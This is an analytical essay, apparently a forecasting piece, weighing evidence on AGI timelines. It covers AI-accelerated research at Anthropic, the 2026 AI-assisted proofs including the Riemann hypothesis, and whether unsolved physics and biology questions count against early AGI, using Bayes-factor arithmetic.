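Suppose the next major improvement takes six months, and each later one needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If each improvement also doubles the speed of research, the second takes 4.5 months, the third 3.4 and the fourth 2.5. Ten improvements take less than two years. If each improvement instead makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the second takes 7.5 months and the third 9.4. Ten improvements then take almost 17 years. AI is speeding up research in both cases, so a forecaster who knows only that AI is helping can't tell which case we are in.

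The case for strong feedback rests mostly on the report METR wrote after 11 weeks at Anthropic, which attributed most of the company's acceleration to AI. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it has lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the loop described above.) Anthropic's researchers still use AI mostly as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. If AI has already nearly doubled the pace while people make the main decisions, the pace could increase much more as AI takes over those decisions. METR saw no evidence of a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should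 they be?* (2026) reports that METR's Cotra has said some of the evidence, taken naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year.

Skeptics can find support in the same report. METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and has little confidence in its conclusion, Infobae reports. The index METR used covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish also noted METR's finding that AI can't yet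 independently make the most important contributions to training models.

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but AI companies also spend money on staff, data and smaller experiments. If these inputs caused most of the acceleration, it should fade once spending stops growing so quickly, whereas it should continue if AI caused it.

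Outsiders can't settle whether the measured trends extend to AGI from the published report. Zvi notes that Anthropic's redactions cover even the analysis of bottlenecks. McCandlish argues that publishing the missing evidence would have shown other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but because of the redactions, both the people who find the report alarming and those who think it is missing too much are working from METR's summary.

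If the staff's 12x is even roughly right for their own work, the company's 2x implies that most of the gain is lost before it reaches the finished models, as in the ten-week project above. If 12x is several times too high, the surveys behind the uplift forecasts may be badly wrong too. The evidence supports a real speedup from AI, probably near METR's estimate, but a single doubling of the pace is compatible with either of the series above. A better test would be whether the pace keeps rising through 2027 without spending also growing faster.

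The AI Futures Project's forecasters have made some allowance for weak feedback. Since August, their model has included the time it takes to train a new AI before its makers can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also gives a 25% chance that, because of steps missing from the model, it would take at least six months to get from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. Lifland adjusts in the other direction, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and manufacturing chips.

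### Does the trend hold for messy work?

Even with strong feedback, AI might only become much better at the tasks that companies can measure. Most jobs also involve tasks with unclear goals and slow or ambiguous feedback, and an AGI would have to do those too.

Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work is the most detailed evidence on this. Part of the 33-fold gap at OpenAI and the 41-fold gap at Google comes from differences in familiarity with the work rather than from messiness. METR times skilled professionals who are new to the task, and Naam acknowledges that someone who already knows the field can be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is only about three- or fourfold.

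A constant gap between the benchmark and real work wouldn't delay AGI by much, even if all of it were real. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, real work is about 18 months behind the benchmark. A growing gap would delay AGI much more, and Naam argues from OpenAI's data for June to October 2026 that the gap is growing.

OpenAI's data on longer tasks may point the other way. Its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October. If their success falls with task length about as steeply as Claude Opus 4.5's did on METR's tests, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own research doubled about every 2.7 months, faster than the horizon on METR's benchmark, and the gap was closing. If success falls one and a half times as steeply, the horizon doubled every four months and the gap was widening slightly. The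 tasks may also have changed, since researchers who trust AI more will probably give it harder work.

Running a business is a messier test of AI than doing research at an AI company. Andon Labs' café and shop lost money, which showed that AI was still bad at running businesses in mid-2026. But newer models have come out since, and two businesses over a few months can't show how quickly AI is improving.

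Some indirect evidence suggests that skills don't carry over easily. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of the benchmark's creators argues that if training a model to do well on one hard-to-check benchmark transferred very well to others, models would probably be much stronger in general by now. The same person is unsure how far good taste on checkable problems extends to problems that are hard to check.

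Nobody has yet measured well whether the gap between checkable and messy tasks is closing. Doing so would be slow and expensive, because someone would have to give the same messy tasks to several generations of models, record how long experienced people take to do them, and have judges score the results without knowing their source.

A forecast could move by years depending on whether AI improves as quickly in real work as it does on METR's benchmark. Suppose AI now completes 16-minute tasks in real work 80% of the time, which is Naam's figure for OpenAI. The length of task it completes that reliably would have to double 9.3 times to reach a month of a person's work, or about 165 hours. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, as on METR's benchmark, AI would get there in mid-2029. If it doubles every eight months, the date would be the end of 2032.

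## What do the mathematical proofs of 2026 say about general intelligence?

Proving theorems is among the least messy kinds of thinking, because the goal is exact and a computer can check the answer. On May 20, 2026, AI resolved a prominent open problem on its own for the first time. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed exactly six months later. The implications for AGI depend on whether skill at such well-defined problems leads to general ability.

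### From unit distances to invariant subspaces

| Date (2026) | Result | What we know about the work |
|---|---|---|
| May 20 | An OpenAI model disproves Erdős's unit distance conjecture | OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems |
| About August 1 | OpenAI's Astra resolves or substantially advances ten open problems | The ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing |
| September 8 | OpenAI's agents solve the Navier–Stokes problem | About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours |
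| October 6 | OpenAI's agents solve 372 problems | Each solution took about three hours of reasoning, on average |
| November 20 | Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis | The work took about six weeks |
| December 2 | Claude settles the invariant subspace problem | The paper is five pages long |

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Paul Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better, and conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows more slowly than n raised to any fixed power above 1. OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had disproved this by finding arrangements with more pairs, using ideas from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that the number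 of pairs can grow at least as fast as n raised to the power 1.014.

According to Wiblin, mathematicians think people missed this partly because nearly everyone believed the conjecture, so few tried to refute it. The method was also tedious, and one mathematician had started using it but given up.

The August results, in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, cover subjects from sphere packing to quantum games. In September the company turned to the equations that describe how fluids move. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, a possibility mathematicians had wondered about for about 90 years. The problem is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each.

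December's result concerns linear operators, which are rules for turning and stretching the vectors of a space. A rotation of ordinary space leaves its axis in place. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space must likewise map some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude built an operator that doesn't, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

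### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100, but about 7.8% of those up to a million. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any number. For a million it gives 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis limits how wrong the formula can be.

The errors depend on the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers, each with a real part and an imaginary part. Some inputs make the function zero, and each of the important ones (the "nontrivial" zeros) adds a wave to the count of primes. The larger the zero's real part, the faster its wave grows, so a real part of 0.9 would produce errors that grow about as fast as x^0.9. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every nontrivial zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, which would mean the error never grows much faster than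 the square root of x. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's estimate is off by less than 1.1 million.

In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American commented that the problem was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. A single zero off the line would make the hypothesis false, so a result about most of the zeros can leave the problem far from solved.

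October's release came much closer. Until then, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1 at large enough imaginary parts. OpenAI's model proved that an entire strip contains no such zeros. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician quoted in Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), wrote that a human who did this would instantly get a Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics.

Alpöge's proof grew out of an older one. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis for a simpler number system, where Sergei Stepanov's method was to construct a function that vanishes several times at every point to be counted. The function can vanish only so many times in total, which limits the number of points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repeated vanishing. In a letter that Zvi reproduces, Alpöge describes steering the work toward a setting that resembled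 a toy problem in which two different ideas already worked together. Claude then filled in what was missing. Among other things, it suggested that the chain of constructions standing in for the repeated vanishing would have to be as long as the square root of the length of the sum they were estimating. Alpöge expected this to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

### How a computer checked the proof

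Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, a theorem is a precise statement, and a proof is code that derives the statement from axioms and earlier theorems. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any doesn't follow, so an AI can't get past it with a merely plausible argument. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

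The kernel doesn't check whether a statement is the one that mathematicians care about. Somebody could define the zeta function slightly wrongly and prove an easy theorem under a famous name. James Maynard of Oxford, who was already 98 or 99% sure of the result, gave this warning in a news report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library therefore compared the statement with the accepted definition, and it matched. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, says that all 175,187 files compiled, several independent checkers accepted the proof, and two further tools confirmed that its five main theorems were the ones Alpöge had announced. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published the log of the checks. Others soon shortened the proof to 76,000 lines.

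### Out of how many problems?

OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems to get the 372 solutions it released in October, a success rate of 9%. Only 127 came with Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The release contained 722 papers, because many problems produced more than one. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers, none of which had a Lean proof. *Slopocalypse*, a scathing post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, says some of the proofs are wrong. If we count only the solutions with Lean code, the success rate is 3%.

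Even 3% would be remarkable, since many of the problems had stumped experts for decades. But OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems and hasn't said which ones its agents failed to solve. The rate would be higher for a list full of obscure questions that few people had seriously attempted than for a list of famous ones. Obscure questions can't fully explain the rate, though, because the solutions include 90 of the top 500 open problems in one ranking that Zvi cites.

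*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, avoids relying on the companies' choices. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, then counts how many have been solved. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Counting mentions probably favors problems from fields that produce many papers, but that bias is very unlikely to explain an increase from at most four a year to 32 in half a year.

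The same analysis found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against the suspicion that AI mostly produces counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs that something is always true.

The evidence had been less clear in August. METR's *Q* (2026), a note on how much discovery has accelerated, looked at older lists of problems, such as Hilbert's, and concluded that mathematics had probably sped up but that the speedup was hard to benchmark.

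The reported computing costs are also incomplete. OpenAI's figure of about $2,000 for the August results covers finding all ten solutions. Willison (2026), who took it to mean $2,000 per problem, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. A commenter on Understanding AI guesses that the model solved at most 1–5% of the conjectures it tried. At those rates, if each failure cost as much as each success, the total would be between $40,000 and $200,000. That is at most $20,000 per solved problem, so including the failures would not make these results expensive.

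OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) on the Navier–Stokes problem alone, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the company spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium problems, and did so only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. A proof from a search this large is weaker evidence of general intelligence than one found in three hours, because a large search needs a way to pick out the rare success, and most jobs have no equivalent of a proof checker.

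### How unexpected was the Riemann proof?

In November 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for a resolution of the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059, based on only 21 people's forecasts. By July 2026 it had moved to the 2040s, and a week before the proof it was 2035, according to Zvi, who thinks the forecasters' real expectation was somewhat earlier because many of them rarely update their forecasts. A forecaster with a median of 2035 who assumed the same chance every year would have given the last six weeks of 2026 a little under 1%. Claude's estimate for a 40-day window was 0.05%.

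Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at UCLA, said 35 days before the announcement that the hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI… maybe 2050", according to Zvi. The New Indian Express reports that Tao already suspected then that the companies were applying whatever they had to the problem.

Tao had underestimated AI only in some respects. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, from December 2025, he predicted that within a few years AI would sweep through the literature and solve thousands of conjectures, some of them high-profile. The October release, ten months later, was a good start. But the Riemann hypothesis was supposed to be different. According to Understanding AI, Tao said in March that mathematicians were pretty sure it would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Alpöge's letter suggests that it took a connection,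 and AI is good at finding connections because it has read nearly everything.

Some people outside mathematics were equally surprised. Superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. But in December 2024, Matt Schwartz had bet the mathematician Daniel Litt at even odds that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won $200.

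### From a theorem to AGI

The argument that these proofs mean AGI will arrive early depends on three premises: solving the problems required very advanced general reasoning, that reasoning carries over to other cognitive work, and whatever AI still lacks is practical know-how that it can learn quickly.

Alexandr Wang accepts all of them. According to Business Today, he considers the proof the pinnacle of intellectual accomplishment and says many physicists would call the atomic bomb a homework problem by comparison. He argues from recent history. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model began to ace an American mathematics contest for teenagers, whose hardest problems, Wang says, take more sheer intellect than everyday engineering or business. Over the next two years, companies supplied the knowledge and practical skills the models lacked, and AI nearly solved coding. Wang expects other fields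 to follow because, he says, AI now lacks only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

But Wang's history is evidence against his conclusion. If contest problems were already harder than everyday business in 2024, then something other than difficulty kept AI from running a business. In mid-2026 AI was still losing money on a café, and the leading model fully completed only about 3% of the month-long office projects in a new benchmark that Wiblin describes. Solving even harder problems wouldn't necessarily fix that. AI did improve enormously at coding, but programs come with tests, so that progress is little evidence of how well AI will do work that doesn't come with tests.

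Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument needs a weaker premise. In a post that Zvi quotes, Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he notes includes making better AI. Those methods need not carry over to cafés, because an AI that excelled at AI research could work out for itself how to do the rest. The argument's strength depends on how much of AI research has quick, definite tests. Small experiments have them, and the best models already beat human experts at choosing which to run. But there is no such test for choosing a research program, and the models were only somewhat better than chance at choosing between the paired proposals in *TASTE*.

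Yudkowsky also points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign for dangerously advanced AI. That makes this result harder to dismiss than earlier ones, which a skeptic could attribute to famous problems that happened to suit AI. Some selection remains, because the companies were trying several Millennium problems, and four of the seven, including P versus NP, are still open.

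People doubt the inference for different reasons. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes a statement by Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians in the race to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, who called that result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Marcus makes the same comparison. But Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas OpenAI describes the model behind the unit distance result as general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics. This weakens the comparison but doesn't prove that reasoning transfers, since general-purpose models also get plenty of practice at mathematics.

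Like Marcus, the mathematician Steven Strogatz stresses Alpöge's guidance. He compares Alpöge and the model to a skillful jockey on a very fast horse. The comparison is fair for the Riemann proof but not for most of October's solutions, each of which came from a single prompt telling the model to resolve the problem.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called what Alpöge released "garbled". Granville was complaining about the missing exposition, not discussing AGI, but his complaint is relevant to AGI because a mathematician's job includes explaining a proof to other people. Lean accepts a correct proof however unreadable it is. The AI did superbly at the part of the job that a computer can grade, but it explained the proof badly. The five-page paper on invariant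 subspaces is some evidence that this weakness isn't permanent.

The unit distance result didn't change Wiblin's AGI forecast in July, because he already assumed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics. He said he would change his mind if AI had sudden insights in which it saw a whole problem differently, because companies don't directly train for those and they might carry over to other research. Alpöge says that Claude had tens of ideas like the one about the square root. By Wiblin's standard, this should be some reason to change the forecast, though it is the account of one participant, who works for Anthropic.

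### Why automatic checking favors mathematics

AI companies train their models partly by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Suppose a model can prove a certain kind of theorem once in 100 tries. After 200 tries, it has an 87% chance of at least one success to learn from, which the program can identify without human help.

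Suppose the same model has a 1% chance of running a café profitably, and each attempt takes two months to assess. Two hundred attempts would take 33 years in one café, or two months in 200 cafés, and would waste a lot of food. Even then, the company wouldn't know whether a profit came from good management or good weather.

Checking also helps after training. A company can run thousands of agents on a conjecture and discard every proof that fails, so one success in 10,000 attempts still produces a theorem. A business such as a café can't discard 9,999 bad decisions and keep the one good one. AI could therefore do spectacular mathematics while being too unreliable for most jobs.

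Steady improvement can also produce a sudden wave of proofs. Suppose a proof takes 500 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the proof less than 1% of the time, but at 99.9% per step, it will finish 61% of the time. Wiblin explains the arrival of useful coding agents in much the same way. If this also explains the proofs of 2026, AI progress may not have sped up that year, but any other long task made of similar steps should become possible at about the same time.

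### Does the skill carry over?

There is very little direct evidence about how much training on checkable answers improves other kinds of work. Wiblin says that outsiders still don't know, years after ChatGPT's release. The AI companies may know from their own experiments, but they haven't published the results. A good test would be to give one copy of a model extra training on proofs, leave another copy unchanged, and compare them on work that neither has practiced.

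The skill seems to carry over to fields close to mathematics. In Prospect's *Meet the ‘Mozart of maths’*, Tao says that hacking into a secure server is "quite similar" to solving a difficult math problem, and worries about a major internet or banking outage within a year or so. A few days before Astra's ten results, Anthropic announced that Claude had found weaknesses in cryptography, another field in which you can test whether an attack works. Theoretical computer science, which is as deductive as mathematics, has also had a series of major results.

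There is less evidence from fields further from mathematics. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes mixed results in physics. In one case, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens and failed to get a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That failure is weak evidence, because the agents that solved Navier–Stokes used about 300 times as many tokens.

Broad benchmarks are more informative. An internal version of Astra solved August's ten problems, yet when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was roughly on the existing trend. A model can evidently resolve decades-old conjectures without being ahead of the trend in general capability. If mathematical reasoning carried over strongly and immediately to other abilities, this score should have jumped too.

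### The Bayes factor each side has to defend

Suppose that before this year's proofs, a forecaster gave Legg's minimal AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. The table treats all the proofs as one piece of evidence because similar models with similar training produced them.

| Position | Bayes factor | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The proofs have no bearing on other work | 1 | 30% |
| The proofs are modest evidence of general progress | 2 | 46% |
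| AI now lacks only know-how | 20 | 90% |

Wang gives no number, but someone who finds his argument convincing should end up near the bottom row. To defend a factor of 20, they would have to say that AI would almost never have produced these proofs by 2026 if AGI were more than nine years away. For example, if the proofs had a 10% chance given AGI within nine years, they could have had only a 0.5% chance otherwise. That is hard to believe, because training on checkable answers could produce the same proofs without general ability.

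The betting on P versus NP shows how large a factor of 20 is. In the week of the Riemann proof, the market's probability that someone would resolve that problem before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%, which implies a Bayes factor of at least 19. Zvi calls this an overreaction, although he thinks the 5% was too low. The Riemann proof is surely better evidence about the next theorem than about whether AI can run a business or learn a new job, so a factor that is too large for P versus NP is probably much too large for AGI.

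A factor of exactly 1 is also hard to defend. More computing power and better training methods would make both early AGI and these proofs more likely, and keeping a long argument coherent is useful in any big project. Wiblin could reasonably have defended 1.1 in July, when AI had one original result of a kind he more or less expected. After October and November, a skeptic would have to explain why hundreds of solved problems, and a proof that came years ahead of nearly every forecast, were no more likely if AI is becoming general. A factor of about 2 is much easier to defend, because it requires only that the proofs had, say, a 10% chance if minimal AGI arrives by 2035 and a 5% chance if it doesn't.

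## Do unsolved questions in other sciences count against AGI arriving soon?

If the proofs of 2026 are a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier, the problems that AI hasn't solved might be a reason to expect it later. The argument runs as follows:

1. A general intelligence could answer the great open questions of science.
2. AI has not answered those of physics, biology or the mind.
3. Therefore AGI is far off.

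Some prominent people accept parts of this argument without drawing its conclusion. Hassabis's strict definition from January 2026 comes close to the first premise, since it requires an AI to produce something like general relativity, but by October he was forecasting AGI for 2028 or 2029. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, defends something like the second premise in *AI and Chiral Fermions* (2026). Woit thinks particle physics has stagnated for decades for lack of a deep insight, and that helping to find it is "far beyond" today's best models. He makes no forecast about AGI.

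Taken literally, the argument fails. Humans are general intelligences, and physicists have not reconciled general relativity with quantum mechanics after about a century of trying. An AI that only matched them could also fail to do it. The second premise also describes only the present. The Riemann hypothesis was still open on November 19, 2026, after 167 years, and Alpöge released the proof the next day.

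The argument is stronger if it rests on AI's apparent lack of deep new ideas rather than its failure to produce final answers. Today's models have read more physics than any person, and companies can run thousands of copies for days. A person with that much knowledge and time would probably have some deep new ideas, but the models mostly seem to extend existing ones. Perhaps they can't form new concepts or recognize which problems matter. Many jobs outside science also require those abilities, and more computing power might not supply them. To support this version of the argument, a skeptic needs to find something that AI is failing at and that a system close to AGI would probably manage.

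### How much can an open question count?

The forecaster in the earlier example gives Legg's minimal AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. The Bayes factor for quantum gravity being unsolved today is lowest if it was certain to be unsolved without minimal AGI by 2035. The factor then equals the chance that quantum gravity would be unsolved today with minimal AGI by 2035. If that chance is 95%, the unsolved question can lower the forecast from 30% to no less than 28.9%.

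Lowering it to 10% would take a factor of about 0.26. The forecaster would have to believe that if minimal AGI is coming by 2035, AI had at least a 74% chance of solving quantum gravity by now. That is a very high chance to give earlier systems, since minimal AGI itself needs only a typical person's abilities.

Listing more open questions adds little, because the questions are far from independent. Those about dark matter, quantum gravity and the early universe all depend heavily on better measurements. Twenty independent questions that each multiplied the forecast by 0.98 would lower it to 22%, but related questions should lower it less.

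### What holds a question up?

A question can stay open because nobody has found the right argument, searched the existing data, or made the necessary measurement, or because people disagree on what would count as an answer. A system close to AGI should be good at finding arguments and searching data. Thinking harder can help design a measurement, but someone still has to make it.

The table gives an example of each obstacle, with invented probabilities. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

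| Obstacle | Question | Chance AI hasn't answered it by now if minimal AGI arrives by 2035 | Chance if it doesn't | Bayes factor if unanswered | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has found the argument | Does P equal NP? | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | 28% |
| Nobody has searched the data | Do public DNA databases contain gene systems that biologists have missed? | 45% | 60% | 0.75 | 24% |
| Nobody has made the measurement | What is the correct quantum theory of gravity? | 98% | 99% | 0.99 | 29.8% |
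| People don't agree on what an answer would be | What is consciousness? | 99% | 99% | 1 | 30% |

If an AI proof settling P versus NP would raise a forecaster's probability that AGI will arrive soon, the forecaster has to lower that probability slightly while the problem stays open. Consciousness is different because researchers disagree about what would count as an answer, and an AI could be right without anyone being able to tell. If an AI produced a complete list of the brain processes that accompany conscious experience, some researchers would accept it as the answer, and others would say that it doesn't explain why those processes feel like anything.

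Defector ranks whole sciences from deductive to inductive and expects AI to have more trouble with the more inductive ones. Sorting individual questions is better, because a single science contains several kinds. Physics, for example, has some questions that need only a long calculation and others that need an experiment nobody can perform.

### Physics that needs only reasoning

AI has done well on physics questions that need only reasoning. Early in 2026, the Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger brought OpenAI a conjecture about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. He had chosen a problem that his collaborators had been unable to solve but that he could state clearly. A public model proposed the answer and an internal one proved it after 12 hours, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026).

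In September, Claude completed a particle-physics calculation that a specialist had publicly challenged AI companies to attempt. The calculation cost between $1,000 and $2,000, and an expert in the field validated the result. Woit writes in *Some HEP-TH News* that Claude appears to have used known methods rather than inventing new ones.

A more ambitious result, from October, concerns the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and every force except gravity. Physicists calculate the effects of the strong force by replacing continuous spacetime with a grid of points, called a lattice. For about fifty years they have struggled to do the same for the weak force, which treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. The obvious lattice versions either contain particles that don't exist or break a symmetry that the theory needs.

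*A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026) proposes a possible solution. A lattice calculation adds up contributions from all the allowed configurations of the particles, and in Craig's formulation, which configurations are allowed depends on the force field. The rule for adding them up therefore includes an arbitrary angle for each force field, and these angles have to be consistent with one another.

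In the 1990s, Martin Lüscher found a way to choose the angles for simple forces like electromagnetism by following the force field as it shrinks to zero. His approach can fail for the weak and strong forces, whose fields interact with themselves, because shrinking such a field can push it outside the range in which the method works. Craig and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra instead compared the allowed configurations on a series of lattices, each with a third of the previous spacing, and combined the differences.

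Lean accepted the formal version of the proof, and a second method gave an equivalent rule. But Craig calls the formulation "one of principle, rather than practice", and nobody has yet shown what theory results as the spacing shrinks to zero. Woit considers the formulation a modest advance over Lüscher's. He thinks physicists had largely abandoned this approach for good reason, and that using AI to develop it further is unlikely to produce anything interesting.

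Craig proposed the strategy, Astra led the final proof, and two outside specialists advised throughout. As far as Woit knows, Craig had never written a paper on lattice theory, so Astra seems to have supplied much of the missing expertise. This is evidence of progress in reasoning, much like the mathematical proofs. Woit mainly criticizes the strategy, and since Craig proposed it, we can't tell from the paper whether AI would have chosen a better one.

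### Quantum gravity

The simplest way to combine gravity with quantum mechanics is to treat gravity as small ripples on a fixed spacetime, but this gives infinite answers. On November 25, 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works for OpenAI, proposed an alternative in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*. He starts with the region between a flash of light spreading out from one event and light converging on a later one. He solves the equations that gravity must satisfy on the region's boundary, applies quantum rules to whatever can still vary, and joins such regions to describe a larger spacetime.

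In a test with pairs of gravitons (hypothetical particles of gravity) that appear and disappear, the method gives a finite result where the usual expansion gives an infinite one. Chandrasekaran also recovers the standard formula for a black hole's entropy. He spent months on the work with GPT-6 Astra, according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026).

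The next day Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London replied in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026) that the paper solves none of the big problems that stalled this kind of approach in the 1980s. He had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles and compare the paper with each. They listed 21 and judged that the paper solves one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim hasn't checked every detail of their work. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* points out that he defends a rival theory.

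His main objections are specific enough for other physicists to check:

- Chandrasekaran derives the black hole's entropy without counting the microscopic states that should explain it.
- He assumes that the theory has the basic symmetry of general relativity instead of proving it.
- His argument that the theory turns into general relativity at large scales uses a mathematical object that he never constructs.

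Other physicists disagreed about the paper's value. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* quotes Woit calling it worthless, while Nirmalya Kajuri says the amount of work in it would have taken years before AI. Atdotde's *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), which also used Claude to examine the paper, concludes that important issues remain before anyone can claim success.

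Oppenheim's objections are all about reasoning, which a physicist can check without an experiment. So if Oppenheim is right, the paper is weak evidence that Astra and a capable user still can't produce a sound theory. However, a theory that passed all three checks might still be wrong about nature. The physicist Hontas Farmer writes in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) that people have already built sophisticated candidates, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but lack the experimental evidence to choose between them. Chandrasekaran's theory describes only empty space and, according to Xataka, doesn't yet predict anything measurable.

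Kevin Goldstein, a theorist at Wits University in South Africa, expects the best mathematicians and theoretical physicists to be machines within five years. He still thinks a unified theory of quantum gravity is highly unlikely in the near future, mainly because experiments can't easily reach the necessary energies, according to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*. For someone with Goldstein's views, quantum gravity would almost certainly be unsolved today whether AGI is near or far, so the lack of a solution is barely evidence against AGI arriving soon (the Bayes factor is very close to 1).

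Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town adds that physicists have not agreed on what someone would need to prove to solve quantum gravity. They do have an agreed statement for Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong force. In October OpenAI announced a proof that a simplified version of the theory exists. Woit then showed, in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, that the official description of the Millennium problem excludes this kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results, which OpenAI didn't have. Without a similar description for quantum gravity, physicists could not settle a dispute about it in the same way.

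Forecasters should be just as careful about moving their dates earlier. Inc. Russia lists the quantum gravity paper among the results that preceded Legg's reported move from 50% to 65%. The Riemann proof could justify part of such a move, but the quantum gravity theory should contribute very little because it may not work.

### A search through existing DNA data

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched public DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours the agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes, selected 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20, according to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026). One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats beside one enzyme's gene. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that biologists turned into a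 tool for editing genes. Biologists already knew about the enzyme, but apparently not about the significance of the repeats.

Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* notes that Anthropic's scientists did the laboratory work on the enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats that Claude discovered. They found that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs, but as of early October nobody knew what the system was for. Not knowing the function isn't evidence against AGI arriving soon, because finding it takes experiments. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) recounts that CRISPR was also an unexplained pattern of repeats when scientists first noticed it.

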